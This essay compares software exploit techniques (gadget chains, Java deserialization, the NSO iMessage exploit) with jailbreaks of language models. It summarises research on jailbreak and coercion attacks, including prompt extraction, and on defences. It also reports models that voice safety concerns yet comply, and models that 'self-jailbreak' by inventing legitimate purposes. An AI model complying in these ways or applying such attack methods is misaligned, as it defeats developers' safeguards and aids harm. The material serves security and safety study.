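In *Is Less Really More?*, Brown and Pande (2019) made 21 reduced versions of 13 software packages and checked whether the remaining gadgets had been in the originals. The number of gadgets fell in every version, by between 2% and 84%. But about a third or more of the gadgets in each version were new, and in roughly half of the versions the new gadgets outnumbered the old.

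The new gadgets come from the compiler. When someone deletes source code, the compiler reorders and merges what is left, which produces different machine instructions with different accidental readings. In one function of libcurl, a library for transferring data, deleting eight lines removed one gadget and created two.

Brown and Pande also measured what the surviving gadgets could do by counting the kinds of operation they provided. Attackers gained abilities in four of the 21 versions by at least one of the three measures used. The most heavily reduced version of libcurl had 40% fewer gadgets than the original, but it provided ten of the eleven kinds of operation that a practical exploit needs, up from nine. In small command-line programs, aggressive deletion usually did reduce what an attacker could do. When the researchers restored two groups of network protocols to a version of libcurl,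 most of the new abilities disappeared.

A larger comparison, *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools* (Brown, Meily and colleagues, 2023), ran ten tools on 20 programs. Only 13% of the attempts produced a program that still worked properly and handled unexpected input, and the tools typically did not significantly improve security.

There is evidence on the other side, from web applications. *Less is More* reports how many known vulnerabilities disappeared when researchers deleted unused functions:

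| Application | Known vulnerabilities | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| phpMyAdmin | 20 | 12 |
| MediaWiki | 21 | 10 |
| WordPress | 20 | 2 |
| Magento | 8 | 3 |

Some of these deletions helped because the flaw itself was in the unused code, so deleting that code closed the attacker's way in. Others left the flaw in place but broke the attack by removing its gadgets, so removing gadgets can stop a particular exploit. Brown and colleagues warn against reading much into counts of known vulnerabilities, since the result depends mostly on where the flaws happen to be and which features the user wants to keep. The difference between the results for WordPress and phpMyAdmin fits that warning.

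### Java's list of forbidden classes

Java provides a close parallel to a list of forbidden behaviours. Java programs often convert an object (a bundle of data with its associated operations) into text or bytes and rebuild it later. This rebuilding, called *deserialization*, can run methods from the object's class. If the incoming data may name any class in the program's libraries, whoever sends the data chooses which methods run and what they run on, even though each class may be harmless in normal use.

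Jackson, a popular Java library for reading JSON data, has an optional setting that lets incoming data name the class to build. From 2017 its maintainers kept a denylist of classes known to be gadgets. Researchers kept finding more, often in libraries unrelated to Jackson, and the list grew to dozens of entries. Applications without the latest release remained vulnerable to newly discovered gadgets, and the maintainers could not list classes in private code they had never seen. In 2019, version 2.10 introduced an allowlist, which lets developers who want the setting specify which classes the data may name. Jackson rejects all others.

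For *An In-depth Study of Java Deserialization Remote-Code Execution Exploits and Vulnerabilities*, Sayar, Bartel and colleagues (2022) ran 256,515 experiments to see which library versions 19 public exploits worked on. They found that a change as small as making a class public could introduce a gadget, and that 37.5% of the libraries they studied had never removed their gadgets. Library maintainers may reasonably think that the fault lies with applications that deserialize untrusted data. The researchers also examined 104 reported vulnerabilities in applications and found that developers did not always fix them completely, and sometimes offered only a workaround that left the vulnerable code unchanged.

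### A computer made from an image format

In *A deep dive into an NSO zero-click iMessage exploit* (2021), Ian Beer and Samuel Groß of Google's Project Zero security team analysed an iPhone exploit by the Israeli spyware company NSO Group. The attack arrived as a message and needed no action from the recipient. It used JBIG2, an old format for compressing scanned black-and-white pages. JBIG2 has no scripting language, but its decoder can combine parts of an image with logic operations such as AND and XOR, and a memory error let these operations act on memory outside the image. The attackers used more than 70,000 JBIG2 drawing commands to build logic circuits, including registers and a 64-bit adder, and ran the next stage of the exploit on the resulting small computer. A defender listing the phone's programmable components would probably not have included a decoder for scanned pages.

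### Blocking a technique and removing its condition

Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that "prevent the exploit" from those that "prevent the corruption". W⊕X and control-flow integrity are in the first group and are meant to limit what an attacker can do after corrupting memory. An attacker who loses one technique can therefore look for another that starts from the same corruption. *How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory* argues that "no set of discrete countermeasures would suffice" against attackers who reuse a system's own mechanisms. Return-oriented programming, control-flow bending and data-oriented programming all depend on memory corruption, so preventing it stops all three.

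Programs can also give up the condition more easily than the gadgets, because no correct program needs to write past the end of a block of memory. They do need addition, copying and conditional jumps, and would be useless without them. The main obstacle to preventing out-of-bounds writes was that the checks slowed programs down. One tool that added part of this protection to existing C programs slowed them by 67%, according to Carlini and colleagues, which helps to explain why defenders spent so long on measures that slowed programs less.

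*Memory-safe languages* such as Rust and Java prevent most memory corruption with checks before and during execution. Google's Android team began to write much of its new code in these languages and mostly left the old code alone. Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. In *Rust in Android* (November 2025), Google reported that the share had fallen below 20% for the first time. The yearly number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share did not fall over those years only because other flaws became more common.

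According to the same 2025 report, Android had about five million lines of Rust code, in which the team had found one potential memory vulnerability, caught before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million for Android's older C and C++ code. The gap probably overstates Rust's advantage somewhat, since people have had many more years to find flaws in the older code, but age is unlikely to account for a factor of several thousand. The one error was in a section where the programmer had switched off some of Rust's checks. A hardened memory allocator made it unexploitable, so a "prevent the exploit" measure was still useful as a second line of defence.

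Attackers can exploit gadgets through Jackson when untrusted data can select any class in the program. Memory safety doesn't prevent this, because Java is already memory-safe. An allowlist of classes largely does, and it is practical for Jackson because most applications expect only a few kinds of object. However, someone has to know which classes the application needs, and the protection fails if one of them turns out to be a gadget.

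A sandbox leaves the flaw and the gadgets in place but restricts what the affected process can reach, such as files, the network or other programs. The separation in nginx had this effect, since a corrupted worker process still could not launch programs. After the 2021 attack, in which the malicious file posed as a GIF, Apple made two changes of this general type. It restricted the image formats that the exposed part of iMessage would decode, and it moved GIF decoding into a tightly sandboxed process called BlastDoor.

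Sandboxes also have flaws. The NSO exploit began inside a weaker sandbox, and its small computer was only the first stage. In a second article, in 2022, Beer and Groß described how the attackers escaped. They exploited logic errors in the services that the sandboxed process was allowed to contact, without any further memory corruption.

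## The view that a programmable model cannot be constrained behaviour by behaviour

Jackson's maintainers added to their list of dangerous classes for about two years before they offered an allowlist instead. Some researchers expect rules about single behaviours to fail in language models for a similar reason. Each rule blocks one behaviour, but people can still combine the model's general operations in other ways. On this view, a model that follows instructions well is in effect a computer and its users are programmers, so a list of forbidden behaviours has the same weakness as a list of forbidden programs.

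### Four operations that work like gadgets

In *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2023) compared the abilities of language models to the gadgets of return-oriented programming. They named four that a user can chain together: string concatenation, variable assignment, branching, and sequential composition (carrying out several instructions in order). The first three match the string machine's JOIN, STORE and BRANCH. Kang and colleagues present the four as sufficient for several standard kinds of attack, but not as a complete list. No developer would want to forbid any of them, since an assistant needs them for ordinary jobs such as filling in a form letter.

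On this view, filters on the prompt can offer only limited protection. Because the halting problem is undecidable, the only general way to find out what a sufficiently complex program will do is to run it. If a prompt is a program and the model is the machine that runs it, a filter that examines only the prompt will sometimes misclassify it.

This argument does not apply to a filter that checks the answer, because the program has already run by then. It also does not establish how hard real attacks are to recognise, since a problem with no general solution can still be easy in most practical cases. Kang and colleagues recommend looking to defences that do not depend on predicting what a program will do, such as sandboxing and memory protection.

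The strongest argument for this view is that attackers exploit the same ability that makes a language model useful. Software defenders could rule out out-of-bounds writes because correct programs never need them, but attackers and ordinary users both need a language model to carry out instructions that its developers never anticipated. The progress that made models better at ordinary writing also made them better at fraud. Kang and colleagues had people rate how convincing scam emails from five models were on a five-point scale. ChatGPT's emails scored 4.42, while those from the original GPT-3, which had no training in following instructions, scored 1.66.

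### OpenAI's filters in early 2023

Kang and colleagues tested OpenAI's defences at the time by writing five scenarios for each of five malicious uses of text. The defences were a filter on prompts, a filter on answers, and training that led the model to give useless replies to malicious requests. They tried each scenario as a plain request and with three types of attack modelled on attacks against ordinary software. An attempt succeeded if it triggered none of the defences. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

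| Use | Plain request | Obfuscation | Indirection | Virtualization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conspiracy theories | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Phishing | 60 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Scams | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fake product promotion | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The defences stopped the plain request in only 12 of the 25 scenarios, so only those 12 can show whether an attack gets past the defences. Obfuscation and virtualization succeeded in all 12 and indirection in 11. No prompt took more than nine attempts to write.

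They reported their findings to OpenAI on 3 January 2023. By the time they released the paper in February, OpenAI had blocked many of the specific prompts, but modified versions still worked. Dullien had predicted this outcome for defences that block one technique at a time.

The experiment supports the view less strongly than its success rates suggest. It tested one company's filters at one time, and they have since changed. Obfuscation, which requires no chaining of operations, also did slightly better than indirection, the type that most resembles a gadget chain. The results are therefore clearer evidence that the filters were weak than that composition is powerful.

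### Ability with code and exposure to coercion

*Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything* (Geiping, Shu and colleagues, 2024) examines whether someone who can type free text into a model can force it to produce anything it is technically capable of producing. The researchers worked mostly with LLaMA-2-7b-chat, a small open model from Meta with extensive safety training, and searched for effective inputs using an algorithm with full access to the model's weights. They measured success by how much of a target text the model reproduced, averaged over 50 completions. In one test, they repeatedly instructed a simulated car dealer's chatbot never to give a refund, and under attack it promised one every time.

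In the broadest pattern across the attacks, the model treated the input as code to simulate or complete and stopped following its training for conversation. Models learn from web text that mixes code with ordinary language, and developers want them to be good at both. Geiping and colleagues therefore think it will be hard to make a model good at code without leaving it vulnerable to this kind of coercion. They conclude that developers should treat any output a model generates from user input as insecure, and that there may be no fundamental fix.

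Their own results suggest that code is only part of the problem. When they excluded code-like tokens from the search, attacks that extracted a model's confidential instructions became less effective but still worked. Even if a developer removed a model's coding ability entirely, much as debloating tools remove unused functions, attackers could probably still coerce the model.

The attacks also had limits. Longer target texts needed longer attacks, and the required length may grow faster than the target, which would restrict how much text a single attack can force. The model sometimes returned to its normal behaviour right after the forced text. Attackers who lack the weights would need inputs that transfer from other models, and Geiping and colleagues did not test such inputs on commercial systems.

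### Image classifiers reprogrammed through their input

Researchers had linked neural networks to weird machines well before chatbots became common. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, took six networks trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories and made them do other tasks without changing their weights. For each task they computed a patterned frame, which they called an adversarial program, and placed a small image in the middle of it. They read the network's first ten categories as the ten possible answers to the new task, so "ostrich" might stand for "ten squares".

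| New task | Accuracy across the six networks |
|---|---|
| Counting squares | 97.6–99.99% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 95.0–97.5% |
| Sorting small colour photographs into ten classes | 59–69% |

The same frame worked for every image in a task, so the attacker did not need to know the right answers in advance. Defensive training against ordinary adversarial images made almost no difference to the attack's success on the one network where the researchers tested it.

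They also explain why a very simple model cannot be reprogrammed like this. Suppose a model is linear, and its input consists of data *x* and a program θ. Its output is then

*v*ₓ · *x* + *v*_θ · θ,

where *v*ₓ and *v*_θ are fixed weights. Changing θ only adds a constant. This can push the model towards the same answer for every image, but it cannot alter what the model does with *x*. Reprogramming needs a network in which the program and the data interact.

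Training also matters. With random weights, five of the six networks reached only 10–45% accuracy on handwritten digits, although the sixth reached 93%. So the attacker was mostly reusing abilities the network had learned for its original task. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) reports that later researchers made the method work for an attacker who can only send queries, and found that it fails on some networks.

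Elsayed and colleagues describe their networks as behaving like weird machines, though they note that the attacker never gains access to the computer running the network. The description suits a photograph classifier fairly well, because counting squares falls outside its one narrow job. A language model is easier to program, since its users can write in plain English, but it is also less weird, because its job is to take on new tasks.

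### What the universality proofs establish

A language model is programmable in one precise sense if it is Turing-complete, which depends largely on the memory it can use. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) notes that a deterministic model with a limited *context window* (the text it can read at once) is equivalent to a finite-state machine, which cannot perform every computation. Schuurmans then showed that Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model, could simulate a universal Turing machine (one that can run any program) when given an external memory to read and write, without any change to its weights.

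That system relied on ordinary program code to interpret the model's output. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) described a system without such code, in which the model processes a string of symbols through a small moving window and adds its output to the end of the string. They proved that 2,027 rules, each turning a pair of neighbouring symbols into one or two new ones, are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine. They put these rules in a prompt for Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 and checked that it applied every one correctly.

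The result assumes that the model always picks its most probable token, with all random seeds fixed, and that the string can grow without limit. The simulation is also slow. Moving the simulated machine one cell to the right usually takes *n*(*n* − 1)² + 3*n* rule applications, where *n* is the number of symbols in the string, and each application is a call to the model. For a string of 100 symbols, that is 980,400 calls.

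Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved a theorem about prompts that comes closest to stating the view formally. It concerns the *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models. There is a single transformer Γ such that, for every computable function φ, some prompt π_φ satisfies

readout(generate_Γ(π_φ · tokenize(*x*))) = φ(*x*)

for every input *x* on which φ is defined. Here *tokenize* and *readout* only convert the input and extract the answer. The prompt contains a program, and Γ writes out a record of each step as it executes the program.

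However, Qiu and colleagues built Γ by hand to interpret a small machine language, with a vocabulary of 23 tokens. They did not train it on text, and the theorem does not cover whether training would produce such a network. The proof also uses a simplified form of attention (the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens) and exact arithmetic, which requires a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the sum of the input length and the running time.

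Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that proofs of this kind do not describe any model in use. If a proof requires the precision or the context window to grow with the input, it describes a family of ever larger models, whereas a deployed model has a fixed size. They show that a fixed model's computational power depends on how the surrounding software manages text that no longer fits in the window.

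| What the surrounding software does | What the whole system can compute |
|---|---|
| Summarises earlier text when the window is full | at most what a machine with a fixed amount of memory can |
| Adds output to the end and slides the window along | what a machine with memory proportional to the input can |
| Lets the model read and write external memory | anything a Turing machine can |

A system of the first type cannot even check binary additions of every length. At the other extreme, if the software can run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete whichever model it contains. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. They prove that no single transformer with finite precision can do arithmetic on expressions of every length, but that an agent with a memory and a few simple tools can simulate any Turing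 machine.

None of these theorems shows that an attack will succeed. A universal machine can run any program, but someone has to supply the program and the data. If a user makes a model simulate a Turing machine step by step, the simulation contains no information about nerve agents unless the user has written it in, and such a user does not need the model. Dullien's objection to Turing-completeness as a test of security also applies here. Cui and colleagues add that a proof of universality does not establish whether a model can learn a computation or use it robustly.

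The theorems about what models cannot compute do not help defenders either, because they concern inputs of unlimited length and an attack can be very short, like the one on Dullien's linked-list server.

### No specification to depart from

Dullien's weird states only make sense relative to an intended machine. The software that runs a language model has an intended machine, because programmers specified how it should multiply its matrices and choose a token. A jailbreak leaves that software working as specified. Developers also describe how they want a model to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, and a jailbreak may well violate that description. But the description is written in ordinary language and relies on judgement. It does not define a set of states with permitted steps between them, so nobody can say exactly which patterns of activity inside a model count as weird.

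Dullien favoured detecting weird states as a defence, but a language model has no defined set of weird states to detect. A probe can look for signs of harmful content in the model's internal activity, but this is a statistical judgement about meaning, with no guarantee of covering every case. Dullien's proof for the array server also has no obvious counterpart for language models, because it depended on a full specification.

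A security property still makes sense without weird states. An attacker can disprove "the model never gives a stranger the customer database" with a counterexample. The basic claim about composition also holds, because the string machine printed *ab* without leaving its specification. Dullien's pessimism about how often flaws are exploitable is harder to carry over, since it rests on experience with corrupted memory.

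### Nothing but authorised use

*Parasitic computing*, which Elsayed and colleagues mention alongside weird machines, is probably a closer match. In 2001 Albert-László Barabási and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame showed how to make other people's computers help solve a logic problem. They split the problem into many small questions and encoded each one in an internet message, so that the message's checksum (a number used to detect transmission errors) was correct only if the answer was yes. The receiving computers checked the messages as the internet's rules require, and their responses revealed the answers. The researchers did not exploit a flaw or break into anything. The method used more computing than it saved.

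When a user asks a language model to store, join and compare pieces of text, the model is doing what its developers built it to do, even if the requests are part of an attack. This supports the claim that there is no bug to repair. The model's owner can narrow what users may ask for or accept some misuse, but cannot restore correct behaviour, because the attack did not disturb it.

The comparison with gadgets is also weaker because the chain itself does not produce the harm. The four operations that Kang and colleagues listed only move text around and control what happens next, and no combination of them can write a persuasive scam. The scam emails in their experiment came from the model's ability to write emails. The chain hid the forbidden task from the filters, but the model still had to perform it.

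A constraint that takes effect while the model is writing a harmful answer could in principle stop it, provided the model or a filter recognises the content. So the gadget comparison counts against rules that depend on how a request looks, and much less against rules about what the answer contains. Rules about content can still miss harm that someone assembles from several harmless answers.

### Instructions that sometimes fail

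Unlike a processor, which almost always adds two numbers correctly, a language model can get any step wrong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) provides three measures of this reliability. *Step accuracy* is the share of steps that are correct, and *task accuracy* is the share of attempts that reach a given step without a mistake. The *horizon length* is the first step at which task accuracy falls below a threshold, normally 50%.

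If mistakes are independent and nobody corrects them, a step accuracy of *p* gives a task accuracy of *p*ⁱ after *i* steps. Task accuracy then falls to about 50% after 69 steps if step accuracy is 99%, and after 693 steps if it is 99.9%. A small improvement in step accuracy can therefore make much longer chains possible. But the simulation needs 980,400 calls, and even at 99.999% accuracy per call, the chance of completing them all without a mistake is about 1 in 18,000. Schuurmans and colleagues avoid this problem by making the model deterministic and checking every rule.

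Qiao and colleagues measured how accuracy changes with length, using 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operations. Three open models worked through each expression in one reply. They then repeated the task as agents, choosing one operation at a time, computing it and writing the result back to a memory. The agents' lead grew as the expressions got longer. At 30 operations it was 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. On short expressions the agents were sometimes no better or slightly worse, because every extra call is another chance to make a mistake.

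| GLM4.5-air, all 1,300 expressions | One reply | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 72.9% | 83.4% |
| Mathematical errors | 341 | 126 |
| Truncated or badly formatted output | 11 | 90 |

The researchers chose these models to illustrate a theorem, so the scores don't indicate what the best systems of 2026 can do. The comparison is more informative because it shows that ordinary software around a model can make it much more dependable over long chains of operations. Anyone who counts on unreliable operations as a safeguard has to expect it to weaken as models and agent software improve.

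Unreliability offers little protection against short chains, and an attacker can try again. If a chain works one time in five and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. Repetition helps most when the attacker can recognise a good result, which is easy with hate speech but much harder for the novice Sharma and colleagues had in mind. Refusals can also vary between attempts. If a model refuses a request 99% of the time and the attempts are independent, someone who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, unless the provider notices and intervenes.

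## The view that a model can judge what the steps add up to

The main objection to the gadget comparison is that a language model might be able to judge what the steps produce together, which a processor running a gadget chain cannot do. When a user asks for several operations in one conversation, the model has all of them in its context window, and it usually has to work out the combined result in order to produce it. It may then recognise the result as harmful and decline. The step-by-step check on the string machine failed because it had no access to what earlier lines had stored, but a model that reads the whole conversation does have access to the earlier steps.

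The objection succeeds only if the model recognises what the request amounts to and acts accordingly. All the parts of the request must also appear in one conversation, which an attacker can avoid by splitting them across several.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI built a training method on this idea for its o-series models, beginning with o1. In *Deliberative alignment* (2024), OpenAI gave two reasons why earlier safety training failed. Models had to answer at once, with no time to think about difficult cases, and they had to guess the rules from large numbers of labelled examples. The new method teaches a model the text of the safety policies and trains it to reason about them before it answers. It has four steps:

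1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data. A reasoning model writes out a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before its answer.
2. For each of many safety-related prompts, OpenAI puts the relevant policy in front of the prompt and records the model's reasoning and answer. A second model that can read the policy filters out poor examples.
3. OpenAI deletes the policy text from the examples and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answers from the prompt alone. The reasoning refers to rules that the model can no longer see, so it has to learn what they contain.
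4. In reinforcement learning, the model produces new answers and a reward model with access to the policies scores them.

The third step is the main difference from earlier methods. OpenAI says that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training with written principles, used the principles to label training data but did not give them to the model being trained. Deliberative alignment also needs no human-written answers.

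OpenAI's example is a disguised request for help with wrongdoing. In its chain of thought, o1 works out what the request means, identifies the attempt to trick it and consults the policy. It then refuses. The disguise does not help the user here because the model has to undo it before it can answer.

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The tests included StrongREJECT, which measures resistance to jailbreaks, and XSTest, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous. o1 improved on both kinds of error, whereas safety training often reduces one but increases the other. But o1 also reasoned better than the other models, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from learning the policies.

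### Safe completions

Deliberative alignment still taught o1 and o3 to choose between complying and refusing. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues kept the policy reasoning and replaced that choice with three kinds of response. The model answers harmless requests directly. If a topic is restricted but not forbidden, it gives general guidance without usable detail. If it cannot safely give even partial help, it refuses, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

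The reward *r* = *h* × *s* then pushes the model towards the safest useful answer. Suppose a complete answer scores *h* = 1 for helpfulness but only *s* = 0.4 for safety, so it earns 0.4. A general overview with *h* = 0.7 and *s* = 1 earns 0.7. A bare refusal is safe (*s* = 1) but almost useless (*h* = 0.1), so it earns 0.1.

OpenAI changed its policy on wrongdoing to match. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for something illegal, and it is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to doing harm. The model should still refuse a user who openly states a harmful aim, even if the information itself would be allowed.

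Since the score depends on the finished answer, a forbidden text that a user has the model assemble from innocent-looking pieces scores badly too.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, using automated graders and four answers to each prompt. They compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, and also trained two smaller models that differed only in the type of safety training. GPT-5 Thinking's rate of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on ambiguous requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones. In the smaller models, safe-completion training improved safety on ambiguous requests but made little difference on malicious ones, and safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity. So some of GPT-5 Thinking's advantage on malicious requests probably came from other differences between it and o3.

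People also compared the answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Models compared | Training | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pair | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Matched pair | Safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe completions | 90% | 56% |

GPT-5 Thinking's remaining failures were milder than o3's too. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. This matters for the practical sense of security, since a leak of general information is less useful to an attacker. But the main test set came from ordinary use of ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how well either model would resist an attacker who kept adapting.

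### Written values for cases the rules miss

Policies sorted by topic cannot anticipate every combination of requests. OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec therefore groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. A new subsection describes how the model should use earlier conversations, stored memories and other context to judge what people intend. A model that followed this guidance would consider where a series of steps was leading as well as whether each step was allowed.

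The Spec asks models to follow a chain of command rather than decide for themselves what is good for the world. OpenAI's earlier explanation, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, described benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one for models to pursue autonomously. Models were to follow the Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. Otherwise, OpenAI said, it would be ruling on moral questions for everyone. The October version keeps an updated chain of command and makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. A user who hides a harmful purpose can exploit this to some extent, because the model can only be faithful to the intention it infers.

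Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, a set of written principles that guides the model's behaviour and is meant to make the values behind it more transparent. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 likened OpenAI's revision of its Model Spec to this approach in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). It also reported that OpenAI acknowledged its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and is exploring training methods to help them absorb its principles. The Spec is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's aims than of how its models behave.

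In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version close to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. A harmful task made of permitted steps is often a difficult case, because each step also has an innocent use.

### Millière's objection

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that standard safety training does not produce judgement. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms can conflict. Millière defines a conflict as norms together requiring two actions when the agent cannot do both. People can often resolve such conflicts by weighing the norms in context. In an example from the philosopher W. D. Ross, someone has to break a promise to prevent a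 serious accident. The duty to keep the promise is real, but the duty to prevent harm is stronger here.

Millière argues that training on people's preferences gives a model no way to judge what the steps add up to. It strengthens a tendency to help and a tendency to refuse, and when a prompt triggers both, the wording determines which one prevails. An attacker can therefore succeed by making the reasons to help more prominent, without hiding anything. The training also generalises mainly to similar cases. A model that has learned to refuse questions about building bombs will usually refuse questions about building missiles, but may well comply when the same request comes in an unfamiliar setting. When developers train the model to refuse in that setting too, attackers find another one.

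Millière points out that models can readily identify an implausible story when asked, and that some effective attacks describe quite plausible situations. This suggests that models fall for such attacks because of how they weigh what they know, rather than because they fail to notice that the user's story is absurd.

Millière also gives examples from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with open weights. In some, the model raised a safety concern in its chain of thought and complied anyway. In others it refused, but its visible reasoning already contained the harmful material. These are individual cases with no success rate. They show that a model can mention a concern without acting on it, but they are weaker evidence about models trained to reason about safety policies, because R1 had learned to reason largely from problems with checkable answers.

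The best reply to Millière starts from that difference: preference training is shallow, but deliberative alignment trains the missing step directly. Safe-completion training strengthens this reply because, at least in training, only one outcome is rewarded when helping clearly conflicts with avoiding serious harm.

Millière considers deliberative alignment promising but thinks it is too early to call the problem solved. On StrongREJECT, o1 resisted the most effective jailbreak techniques better than GPT-4o but still failed against 28% of attacks. On Gray Swan Arena, a platform where volunteers attack models, attacks succeeded slightly more often against o1 than against GPT-4o. These figures predate safe completions, but they show that learning the policies was not enough to make the first model trained that way reliably resist attacks.

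People also fall for manipulation, especially when they are rushed or overloaded. Millière claims that deliberation explains why people resist these attacks better than language models do, not that it makes anyone immune, and that the aim should be for AI systems, which don't have these limitations, to do better than people.

This view also counts against removing dangerous knowledge from models. A model often needs to know a field to recognise a harmful request in it, and one that knew no chemistry could hardly tell what a series of chemistry questions added up to. Removing an operation, the first of the three repairs to the string machine, may therefore weaken the judgement this view depends on.

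### What happens inside the model

If jailbreaks work by changing how harmful a request appears to the model, researchers might be able to detect or reverse the change. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for it in seven open chat models, using 26 classes of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. They worked with *activations*, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. For each class *j* they calculated a jailbreak vector

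*v*ⱼ = (1/|*D*|) Σ (*a*_with − *a*_without),

where *D* is a set of harmful requests, and *a*_with and *a*_without are the activations at the end of each request with and without the jailbreak. The vector is the average change that this class of jailbreak makes.

They then subtracted each vector from the activations while the model responded to jailbreaks that had previously worked, most of them from other classes. In the four more vulnerable models, the average success rate fell from 100% to below 14%, whichever class the vector came from, and in most cases to below 5%. With random vectors of the same size, it fell to between 57% and 71%.

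One of the classes came from the gadget-style attacks of Kang and colleagues. The researchers built a vector from this class for two models, and subtracting it cut the average attack success rate to 1.15% in one and to zero in the other. At least in these models, an attack that splits up a request seems to have a similar internal effect to attacks that don't. This is encouraging for the view that a model can judge the whole, because a defence aimed at that effect would not have to recognise the chain of steps.

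Ball and colleagues also computed a harmfulness vector from pairs of harmful and harmless questions to find out what the shared effect was. Successful jailbreaks usually made the model's activations less similar to this vector, as if the request seemed less harmful. When the researchers removed the harmfulness component from the jailbreak vectors, subtracting what was left was much less effective at preventing jailbreaks in most models. In Vicuna 13B, average jailbreak success was 2.3% after subtracting the full vectors and 48.0% after subtracting the reduced ones, but in MPT 7B it rose only from 4.5% to 6.6%. The jailbreaks that most reduced similarity to the harmfulness vector were also not the most successful. A reduced perception of harm therefore appears to be central in most of these models, but not the only mechanism.

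Subtracting the vectors also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by up to 2.8 percentage points for the Vicuna and MPT models, up to 5 for the Llama models and 16 for Qwen. Ball and colleagues expect that better-tuned interventions would lower performance less.

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2025), Kirch, Weisser and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained probes on the models' activations to predict from the prompt alone whether an attempt would succeed. On methods seen in training, the probes were at least 70% accurate in all five open models and above 80% in three. They then left one method out of the training data and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and in many cases the probes did worse than guessing. Accuracy stayed higher only in a Mistral model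 with no specific safety training.

Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to steer the models towards refusal. Without steering, the models complied with 21.0% of a set of plain harmful requests. Steering with a linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, reduced this to 15.2%. Steering with a small neural network, which can also respond to combinations of activations, reduced it to 4.8%. They conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit different features of a prompt and that the model encodes these features non-linearly, but they do not rule out a universal feature that their probes could not find.

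The disagreement affects what kind of defence could work. If most jailbreaks depend on lowering perceived harmfulness, restoring it would also stop attacks that nobody has invented yet, much as preventing memory corruption stopped several exploit techniques at once. But if each method uses its own features, a defence trained on known attacks has the same weakness as Jackson's denylist, and every new method may need a new fix.

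Both findings could be partly right. Ball and colleagues showed that one intervention can reverse many jailbreaks, while Kirch and colleagues showed that a detector trained on some jailbreaks often misses others. Different prompts might disturb a model in different ways that all lower its perception of harm. But the models in both studies had at most 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and much larger models with policy training may not work the same way.

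### Reasoning that leads away from refusal

Deliberation can also undo a refusal. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) studied open models trained to reason on mathematics, science or programming problems. They gave nine of these models the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, without a jailbreak, and had a language model rate how harmful the final answers were. The models gave unsafe answers to between 60% and 95% of the requests, up from fewer than 5% before reasoning training.

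In many of these failures, the model's chain of thought justified complying with assumptions that nothing in the request supported, for instance that the user had a legitimate professional reason or that the question was hypothetical. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking and found it in roughly 20–60% of the unsafe answers, depending on the model. The family of models they examined most closely, s1.1, had learned to reason from only 1,000 examples. The phrases typical of self-jailbreaking did not appear in that training data.

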